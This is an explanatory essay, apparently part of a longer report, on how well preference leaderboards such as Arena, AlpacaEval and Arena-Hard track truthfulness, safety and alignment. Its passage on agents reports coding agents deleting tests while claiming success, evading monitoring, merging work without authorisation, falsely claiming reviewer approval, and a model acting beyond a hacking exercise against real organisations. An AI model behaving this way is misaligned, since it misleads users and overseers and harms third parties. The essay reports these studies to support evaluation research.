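IFEval's success suggests that ordinary tests contain information about preferences, even if their total scores don't show it. Gutierrez and colleagues tried to extract that information by weighting some questions more heavily than others.

The researchers started with 21,065 questions from five existing tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning, and the results of 4,364 models. They then trained a program to weight each question so that the preferred model in any pair would usually have the higher weighted total. They used smaller models for training and tested the weights on larger models that had been left out.

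For models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the unweighted total correlated at 0.33 with a ranking by helpfulness. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.71. It also raised the share of model pairs in the right order from 60.5% to 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, Gutierrez and colleagues took these rankings from the scores of reward models, not directly from human votes, and the result depended heavily on which reward model they chose. With a second reward model for helpfulness, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.39. So the experiment shows that exam results can predict a reward model's preferences, sometimes fairly well, but it doesn't show how well they would predict a new set of human votes.

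The method also needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for its best results. As few as 20 models could be enough if they were the right ones, but the researchers found no way to identify those models in advance. They also acknowledge the more basic difficulty that the method needs a reliable preference ranking to learn from, and anyone who already has one may not need another benchmark.

### Learning from the voters themselves

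Arena does have such a ranking. To place new models on it quickly, Arena introduced reward-model ratings in July 2026, called AutoEval and based on millions of votes. AutoEval gives a new model real prompts from the site, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models. Arena then combines the resulting artificial votes with the human votes on the other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. This takes less than an hour, while collecting enough human votes takes days.

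To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released after that date. Once people had voted on the same models, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Arena also reports how often AutoEval picked the better of two models, which is more informative because a wide range of models can inflate a correlation. AutoEval was right more than 90% of the time when the models' ratings differed by more than 10 points, and always right when they differed by more than 15. Voters choose a model with a 10-point lead only about 51.4% of the time, so AutoEval can detect differences that most users would never notice.

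The reward model also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. This is expected, because the reward model has learned from the people whose votes it predicts, while GPT-5 has to apply its own standard for a good answer.

AutoEval's figure of 0.98 matches AlpacaEval's in 2024 and could fall in the same way. Arena tested it only on models that came out in the three months or so after the training data ended, and Arena notes that users' preferences change over time. But unlike with AlpacaEval, Arena can keep retraining AutoEval on new votes and giving it new prompts. As long as it does so, AutoEval is a good substitute for Arena's voters when a model has just come out. AlpacaEval can still be used to tell a weak model from a strong one, but its 2025 results are too poor for choosing between strong models. Arena-Hard is somewhere between AlpacaEval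 and AutoEval.

But a reward model learns the voters' mistakes along with their good judgement. If voters tend to choose a confident answer with a wrong date over a hesitant one with the right date, AutoEval will learn to do the same, and this won't lower its correlation with the votes.

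## Does a higher preference score mean a more truthful, safer model?

Voters' mistakes would matter less if the models they preferred were usually also the most truthful and the safest. Researchers can check this by comparing models' preference scores with their results on truthfulness and safety tests. As models have improved, preference scores have risen along with some measures of truthfulness or safety. But among models of similar ability, the one that people or LLM judges prefer is often no more truthful or safe than the others, and sometimes less.

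### Testing honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Many papers on new training methods claim in their abstracts that the methods reduce harm or make answers more accurate, but report results mainly or only from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined whether a better preference score supports such claims. They combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, a benchmark of 152,380 questions with known correct answers.

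The benchmark starts from the principle that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which the company Anthropic made popular. Feuer and colleagues turn each part into something a computer can mark:

- A model is more honest if it does better on tests of world knowledge.
- It is more helpful if it does better on tests of following instructions.
- It is more harmless if it does better on safety tests, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests.

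One model is better aligned than another only if it does better on all three. If it does better on two and worse on the third, neither model can be called better aligned.

The definition of honesty is the most doubtful of these. Feuer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, though they accept that honesty involves more than knowledge. But a model can be honest about how little it knows, and knowing a lot doesn't prevent it from lying. A lower honesty score on SOS-Bench therefore means that a model knows less, not that it deceives people more.

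Most of the experiments use versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Feuer and colleagues tested versions trained on three collections of example conversations (Tulu, UltraChat and Magpie). They tested each version before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
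|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then preferences | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then preferences | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preferences | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The model in the last row won more than nine times as many of its Arena-Hard comparisons as the model in the first row. But the model in the first row scored higher on knowledge, instruction following and safety, so it is better aligned by this definition. Its lead on instruction following is only just larger than the margin of error. Across all six models, the rank correlation of the Arena-Hard score is about −0.6 with knowledge, −0.8 with instruction following and −0.3 with safety. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results show no sign of a positive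 one.

The results look a little better for Arena-Hard when each model is compared only with its own earlier version. Preference training raised the win rate in all three cases. Safety also rose each time, though by less than one point in two cases, while world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three. A developer who watched only the win rate would have correctly concluded that safety had improved but missed the loss of knowledge.

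The choice of models probably explains most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the close match between IFEval and Arena's votes. Liu and colleagues' models ranged from weak to strong, whereas the six in the table all started from the same Llama model. These six differ less in general ability, so their style of answering has more influence on which one wins.

Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models on two preference benchmarks and two broad collections of questions with known answers, HELM and LiveBench. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. The scores from Arena-Hard's LLM judge correlated at only 0.40 and 0.51, respectively. The abstract of *Style Outweighs Substance* states that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is too strong for these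 numbers. With only eight models, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about −0.1 to 0.93. The difference between the human votes and the LLM judge is also too small to be reliable with so few models.

### What do LLM judges reward?

To find out why a judge might prefer the worse model, Feuer and colleagues asked four LLM judges to compare answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. Ranking the models by style gave exactly the same order as ranking them by overall verdict, a rank correlation of 1. The correlation with the overall ranking was 0.96 for completeness, 0.91 for correctness, 0.83 for safety and 0.10 for conciseness.

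Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than the instructions call for. But a judge that favours an answer overall may give it good marks for everything, so the verdict could be influencing the style grade rather than the reverse. Correctness also correlates strongly with the verdict, so these figures alone do not show that judges ignore it. Most models got nearly the same safety grade, perhaps because Arena-Hard's technical instructions rarely give a model the chance to do anything unsafe.

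A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the answers from the Magpie model with preference training, altered them all in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
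| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating in tone | 96% |

If the original win rate had been 40%, the false answers would still have won about 35% of the time, but the sarcastic ones less than 2%. Few users want a sarcastic assistant, but most would prefer a rude answer to a wrong one, at least on important questions.

It isn't clear, though, whether the judge failed to detect the false facts or detected them and didn't penalize them. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while a single false statement may be hard to detect in a long answer, especially for a small model. A judge that misses errors needs better knowledge or a way to look things up, but one that detects errors and doesn't penalize them needs different instructions.

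Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's instructions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, including one for questions to historians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the judge had scored mainly on correct content, the ranking would probably have changed more, because a model that is good at programming may not know much history. The models' general writing style, however, stayed the same across subjects. According to Feuer and colleagues, the small Magpie model ranked above a version of GPT-4 because it gave long, instructive and blandly polite answers to everything.

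The experiments are limited to one LLM-judged benchmark, in English, and mainly to small models and judges from 2024. A newer judge would presumably catch more false statements. The safety scores may partly measure how capable a model is, not only how safe it is. Feuer and colleagues also admit that their definition assumes one model is better aligned for everyone, which people with different values may not accept.

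### Checking two million claims

None of this shows how often human voters, as opposed to LLM judges, reward false answers. Arena investigated that in July 2026 by checking the facts in answers its users had already voted on. The votes and the fact-checks therefore concern the same models, the same requests and even the same answers. The check has four steps:

1. Arena takes a random sample of contests, each with two answers to one request.
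2. It splits the answers into single claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. The US president's age counts, but whether the president is doing a good job doesn't, and neither does the age of a boy in a made-up story.
3. AI agents search the web and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that have already been verified.
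4. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and the larger the gap, the more decisive the win.

If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false. A model that makes no checkable claims therefore can't lose on factuality. An answer with one true claim also narrowly beats an answer with nineteen true claims and one false claim, even if the longer answer is far more useful.

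By July, Arena had checked over 2 million claims from about 130,000 contests in ordinary text chats and 40,000 in chats with web search. Answers in the text chats averaged five checkable claims, of which 87% were true. That is about two false claims in every three answers. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers would contain at least one, though a bad answer probably contains several.

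Models that win more votes tend to be more factual, but Arena describes the correlation as weak and the two measures as "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. One reason is that declining to answer avoids false claims but disappoints the person who asked. Another is that a long answer full of factual claims can seem thorough and win the vote even if some of the claims are wrong.

A third reason may be that many models differ too little in accuracy for voters to notice. If 88% of one model's claims are true and 86% of another's are, the second makes on average only one extra false claim in every ten answers of five claims each. Even a voter who checked every claim would usually have no factual reason to choose between them. But those extra errors would add up over millions of conversations.

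### Which models gain from fact-checking?

Arena used the checks to build a second ranking that combines factuality with votes. It fits one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to both kinds of result, choosing the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact-checks

where w is the weight on factuality. At w = 0 the ranking depends only on votes, and at w = 1 only on facts. (The full formula also includes a small technical penalty.)

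Suppose A and B are the only two models. Voters choose A 55% of the time, but A gets only 30% on factuality. With Arena's default weight of 25%, A's combined score is 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 30 = 48.75%, so B moves ahead. If voters had chosen A 60% of the time, A would have stayed ahead with 52.5%. Arena says that at this weight, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That is plausible because the leading models are so close in votes, but an inaccurate model could still come first if voters liked it much better than the rest.

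The ratings of most top models fell as the weight on factuality grew, with large differences between companies:

| Models | Change in rating as factuality counts for more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT, SpaceXAI's Grok | Rises or stays level |
| Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini | Falls or stays level |
| Most open-source models | Falls |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Baidu's Ernie 5.1 | Falls steeply |

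Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 were exceptions among the open-source models. The pattern was similar when the models could search the web. Overall, people tended to prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were more factual, so the choice between the two companies could depend on which measure is used.

The changes over time are stronger evidence that Arena votes don't track truthfulness. Nearly every company's models became more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more factual. The factuality of Anthropic's and Google's flagship models stayed about the same for a year. The most factual Gemini models were still the old 2.5 series, and Grok became much less factual with version 4.1 before later versions recovered.

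Models made the fewest false claims in mathematics and the most in legal and government tasks. Many people ask a chatbot about the law because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily recognize a false one and vote against it.

The combined ranking still depends on how well the AI agents check facts. If an agent finds a common myth repeated online and treats it as true, it will mark down a model that corrects the myth. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and an agent that spends time searching has an advantage over a voter who has skimmed two answers. But factuality is only one part of honesty, because an answer can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

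### What voters cannot see

Fact-checking at least works on the same text that voters read. But when a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, much of what it does never appears in its final answer. Arena counted 128,244 agent sessions in one week. The model used at least one tool in 75.6% of them and ran commands on a computer in 41.1%. Users can often inspect these steps, but reading the model's summary at the end is much quicker.

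An agent's summary of its work may be false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In one session, an agent had to convert automated tests to a new system. It failed to convert one test and deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its report to the user said "Integration Tests Converted" beside a green tick. A user choosing between this report and an honest one that admitted a test was missing could easily choose the false one.

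Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents added their changes to the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

Pairwise votes are poor at detecting failures this rare, even when users can see them. Suppose two models are equally good except that one seriously misreports its work in 2% of tasks. If voters noticed every time and always voted against it, that model's win rate would fall only from 50% to 49%, or about seven rating points. The penalty depends on how often the failure happens, not on how much damage it does, so losing a vote for deleting a database lowers the rating as much as losing one for writing a dull paragraph.

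Some failures only come to light later. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with access to email and files, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The user who asked for the deletion would have had reason to be satisfied until someone else found the data.

In other cases, the model harms people who have no vote. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Someone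 who compared runs only by whether the model found the data would not have known about these actions.

Sometimes the voter wants the harmful result. A person who asks for help with a scam will presumably prefer the answer that helps, and the intended victim doesn't get to vote. In December 2026, Arena published its first safety ranking of agents, which covers such requests, according to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in an environment without internet access. Other models then judged whether the agent had really helped.

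On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did best, complying in 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, complying in 44.2%. Over five attempts at each request, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request on each attempt, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests fairly reliably and others unreliably.

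Compliance also depended on what the agent did first. Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with only 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, so a person who read only the final message would see a proper refusal.

Arena calls this ranking a preview. In the test, no human argues back or rephrases the request, and closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini aren't yet included. So it can't show whether the models Arena's voters prefer are safer than the rest.

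### The Alignment Index

Arena does cover the leading closed models in its Alignment Index of October 2026, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena looks for failures such as deleting files without permission, crediting a statement to the wrong source and falsely claiming to have run a check.

The scale matters because such failures are rare. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point. With 100 sessions per model, a 2% rate would be hard to tell from zero.

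Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. Several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

The closest available comparison is with the same models' performance as agents. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks agents on programming tasks by whether they complete the task, whether users praise them or complain, how well they respond to correction and how reliably they run commands. On 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second out of 69 entries and GPT-6.1 Sol was thirteenth, both at their highest effort setting. Opus 5.5 was also well ahead of Sol in Arena's overall agent scores. Yet both were among the best on alignment, where several models ranked above Opus 5.5.

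These places are only roughly comparable because the two rankings are six weeks apart and the coding list counts a model more than once if it runs at several effort settings. The version can also matter a lot, since Fable 5.2 was first on the coding list and Fable 5.1 was tenth. Still, it would be risky to assume that a model with a large lead in coding is also less likely to overstep its instructions or misreport its work.

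Arena's findings also give preference scores some support. Arena found that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, and voters generally prefer newer models too. Someone who knew only that one model had a far higher vote rating than another, because it was two generations newer, could reasonably guess that it would also do better on the Alignment Index. The guess would be much less reliable for two models released in the same month. Both scores might also rise because models become more capable in general, in which case the votes would not be measuring good conduct itself.

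### Are votes and checks meant to work together?

Arena calls preference and factuality "complementary signals", each incomplete on its own, and does not claim that votes detect false statements. A model that refused every request would make no false claims and delete no files, but nobody would want to use it. Votes are very good at exposing that kind of failure. They also reflect tone, clarity and relevance, which can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

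This is a good defence of collecting votes, but it doesn't justify citing a single preference score as evidence of alignment in the broad sense. If fact-checks add information that votes lack, a paper that reports only votes omits it. Arena introduced its factuality adjustment as an option that visitors had to switch on, so the default ranking still left it out. How much weight each measure should get is a separate problem, and the default of 25% is Arena's own choice.

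That choice has commercial consequences, because Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It launched its paid service for AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026. Arena announced the Alignment Index on the same day as a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion, and said the world needed a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use.

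A company in this position has reason to keep its customers happy, but also to protect its reputation for fairness, since a ranking nobody trusted would be worth little to them. Arena has published results that embarrass large developers, such as Gemini's declining factuality, which counts in its favour. But it decides which failures the index includes, how much each counts and which models judge them, and a small change in any of these could reorder companies with similar scores. Zhang's study provides some outside confirmation that agents misreport their work, but to confirm Arena's ranking of who does it least, another organisation would have to test the same models independently.

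## Whose preferences does the score average?

Arena's ratings average the preferences of whoever visits the site and votes. Researchers judge AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by how well they match Arena's rankings, so the credibility of both depends on those same voters.

### Who votes on Arena?

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. By January 2026, LMArena had grown to more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. LMArena's website lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among them, but the list doesn't show how large each group is, so the users could be mostly programmers or a cross-section of the public.

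The voting data give some information about who votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that slightly more than half of the prompts from April to July 2025 were in English, compared with 77% of conversations up to January 2024, and that about 26% involved coding. Some people also vote far more than others. One session, presumably by one person, contained at least 118 votes, and Arena counts them all, although Angelopoulos has compared voting on Arena to democracy.

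Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Outside researchers can hardly do this with Arena's public data. The language of the prompt is the only clue to a voter's background, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*.

Arena's separate rankings for fields such as medicine and law don't solve this, because Arena sorts the prompts by field, not the voters. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar service, run by Scale AI, where users' job titles were known. Health professionals wrote only 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals wrote less than 4% of the legal ones. If Arena's visitors are similar, its medical ranking mostly shows which answers patients like, not which ones doctors would approve of.

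Gu and colleagues analysed about 108,000 votes and found that profession affected which models people preferred, even on the same broad topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models much higher than other users did.

### How well did the crowd agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes they had collected on a random sample of 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They looked up facts online and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

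| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd and expert 1 agree | Crowd and expert 2 agree | The experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The crowd agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues think this was mostly because voters made mistakes or missed factual errors. They still conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

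But GPT-4 Turbo was much the better model, so agreement was easy. Against Llama 2 13B, the crowd chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it at those rates but otherwise at random would agree in about 75% of contests, so 72.8% agreement is no better than chance. The other three crowd figures are 5 to 12 points above chance. Still, the crowd picked the same overall winner as the experts in both match-ups, which matters more for a leaderboard than agreement on single answers.

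The experts' expertise was also only in careful checking, which helps with facts but gives a graduate student no special authority on how blunt a reply to a grieving friend should be. Researchers have to recruit people outside this group to find out whether their tastes differ.

### Do other groups rank models differently?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four anonymous models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated the answers on a slider.

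The rankings depended on where people came from. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of this is probably chance, because when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole group, the results varied so much that no clear favourite emerged among the top ten models.

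PRISM's overall ranking also differed from Arena's, with OpenAI's GPT models doing significantly worse and Zephyr 7B, a small open model, doing significantly better. It isn't clear how much of this is due to who rated the models, because the conversations differed too. PRISM's were more about politics and values and less about coding, and Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words. Participants also gave low ratings to refusals, which are more common on controversial topics.

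HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific, has a much larger sample. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the US and UK. Prolific recruited them from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and picked a winner. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the results to match the census.

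Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. Among the same age groups in the UK, it came second and tenth.

These shifts matter to someone choosing a model for older users, but the groups' rankings were similar. If every model moved by 2.8 places, the rank correlation with the overall ranking would be about 0.94, though uneven moves would lower it somewhat. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of the movement must be noise.

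Language can divide voters more sharply. Khalaf and colleagues sorted Arena's votes by the language of the prompt and looked for pairs of models that language groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five most disputed pairs, two language groups picked at random, weighted by size, would disagree about the better model 42–47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Claude Opus 4 Thinking on non-English prompts, although Claude was the stronger model overall. Groups disagree much less about most other pairs.

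### What if no model offers what people want?

A vote can only record a choice between the answers on the screen. Someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss may want a reply that draws on their faith. If both models give secular advice, that person will pick the better secular answer, and the vote will count as support for the model that wrote it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this might happen. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday prompts, people chose among four answers. In most cases, two leaned towards opposite values, such as tradition versus secular reason, or security versus self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

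People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reason and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, 60–80% of these sets had no answer that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security.

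The 41% may make the models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues wrote the options to bring out differences in values, and their main analysis leaves out the times when people chose Llama's ordinary reply. Differences in values would hardly matter for a request to fix a spreadsheet.

Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It is meant for training models rather than ranking them, so it doesn't show how a leaderboard would differ between countries. But it does suggest that recruiting more varied voters isn't enough if the models all give them similar answers.

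### How can the worse model win the vote?

Even with a perfectly representative crowd and varied answers, votes leave out how much people care.

Suppose model A puts its answers in tables and model B writes plain text. Seventy per cent of people find the tables slightly handier and gain 1 unit of satisfaction from having A instead of B. The other 30% use screen readers that garble the tables, and they lose 4 units. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so people are worse off on average with A.

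If each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula for their own utilities, the 70% who gain 1 unit from A choose it about 73% of the time, and the 30% who lose 4 units choose it about 2% of the time. A therefore wins with 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of the vote.

The people with screen readers already vote against A 98% of the time, so even if A became twice as bad for them, that share could rise by at most two percentage points. Collecting more votes would only make the 52% figure more precise.

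Sliders like PRISM's let people show how strongly they feel, but Kirk and colleagues admit that ratings are harder to compare between people than choices are. The example avoids this problem only by assuming that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which no benchmark can check.

### How much can voting lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large such losses can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and let people vote as in the example. People often vote against their own preference when a parameter β is small, but when β is large, even a slight preference nearly always decides their vote.

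The distortion of a method is

highest possible average utility / average utility of what the method chooses

for the worst possible population, with unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. On this scale, the example has β = 4. The majority gets 0.25 from A and 0 from B, and the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The averages are 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.3 / 0.175 = 1.71.

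Gölz and colleagues compare two ways of training a model on votes. In the standard one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a single Bradley–Terry score to everyone's votes, as if they all came from one person, and train the model to write answers with high scores. A popular shortcut called DPO has the same distortion. Nash learning instead looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time.

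If each person votes only once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D. RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, which is roughly twice D.

| β | How often someone votes for an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
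|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse when voters are more decisive, because hesitation gives some information about how much people care. If people always vote for what they prefer, a mild preference and a strong one produce the same votes.

The table assumes that training can change the model freely, but developers usually keep it close to the original. Under that constraint, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare it is unbounded. Nash learning still guarantees D, but it would also choose A in the example, because it too is given only the fact that A wins 52% of the votes.

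These results apply to leaderboards because Arena fits the same kind of Bradley–Terry score as RLHF. Gölz and colleagues conclude that, for large β, the top model on Arena could give people, on average, only about 1/β as much utility as another listed model. They also worry that the loss could be unlimited because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. But if Arena still weights every pair of models equally, that risk should be much smaller.

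The bounds are for the worst possible population, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the loss from Arena's real rankings. The loss can be large only when a minority has a lot at stake and the majority hardly cares. That may be common for accessibility or for advice in a crisis, but is probably rare for requests to debug a program, where nearly everyone wants code that works.

### Can majority preferences form a circle?

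Voting has another problem that doesn't depend on how much people care. Suppose three people rank three models:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent order, but the majority's preferences form a circle. The circle here comes from disagreement between people, though models that are good at different tasks can also produce one even when judges agree.

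Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on the mix of voters, even though each group's preferences stay the same. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 60% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 beats model 3 with 56% of the vote and is the clear winner. If only 40% are, model 3 beats model 1 with 56%, and there is no clear winner because each model loses to another.

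Khalaf and colleagues found that no other model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's real votes when all languages were combined, so circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) didn't affect first place.

### What could replace a single average?

Pluralistic alignment aims to serve people with different values instead of one imaginary typical user. Sorensen and colleagues gave an influential account of it in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proposals include personalisation, distributional alignment and better voting rules. Personalisation gives each user answers that suit them, while distributional alignment makes a model's answers vary about as much as people's views do.

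Models built for these goals get very different ordinary win rates. Suppose 70% of people prefer a secular answer and 30% a religious one. A majority model always gives the secular answer. A personalised model gives each person the answer they prefer, so it ties with the majority model for 70% of people and wins for 30%. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%.

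A distributional model gives the religious answer 30% of the time, whoever is asking. When it does, only 30% of people prefer its answer to the majority model's. The rest of the time the two models give the same answer and split the votes evenly, so the distributional model's overall win rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%. A developer would therefore lose votes by making a model that reflects the range of public opinion. The personalised model would gain votes, but only if it had information about the voter, and Arena's voters are anonymous.

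Khalaf and colleagues propose a voting rule that produces a small set of models, each with a probability, instead of a ranking. The rule chooses them so that a model drawn at random from the set does as well as possible in whichever language group likes it least. For Arena's votes, the set contained Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Drawing from this set, rather than always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the win rate in the worst-off group and lowered it modestly in the best-off groups.

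A company that offers several models could use such a set directly, preferably by giving each group the model it likes instead of picking one at random. The set is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one.

### When is one average enough?

If everyone prefers A to B, none of these problems arises. A has the higher average utility however much each person cares, and changing the mix of voters can't reverse the result. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar result for groups. If one model beats or ties with every other model in every group, their method can simply choose that model.

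People sometimes have nearly the same preferences. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, on all four specific qualities that people judged, and among older people in both countries. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average scores were 86 to 89 out of 100. For reflecting the participant's own values, the average was 54 and opinions varied widely. One average is therefore probably adequate for comparing a weak model with a much stronger one on practical tasks. It is least reliable for comparing models of similar quality on questions about religion, politics or personal life.

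Kirk and colleagues point out that even the most popular model in their US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because chance would give 25% with four models, and a model can beat each rival one-on-one without being most people's first choice.

Agreement between groups can also hide disagreement within them. If 30% of every age group, ethnic group and political party used screen readers, model A would win 52% to 48% in all of them, and breaking the results down by group would show complete agreement. Finding that minority requires several votes from each person, because someone who rejects every answer with a table is easy to notice after 20 votes but not after one. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per person, enough for this kind of analysis. A leaderboard could do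 the same by linking each regular visitor's votes with an anonymous ID and checking whether the same people keep voting against the leading model.

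## Would perfectly measured preferences be the right target?

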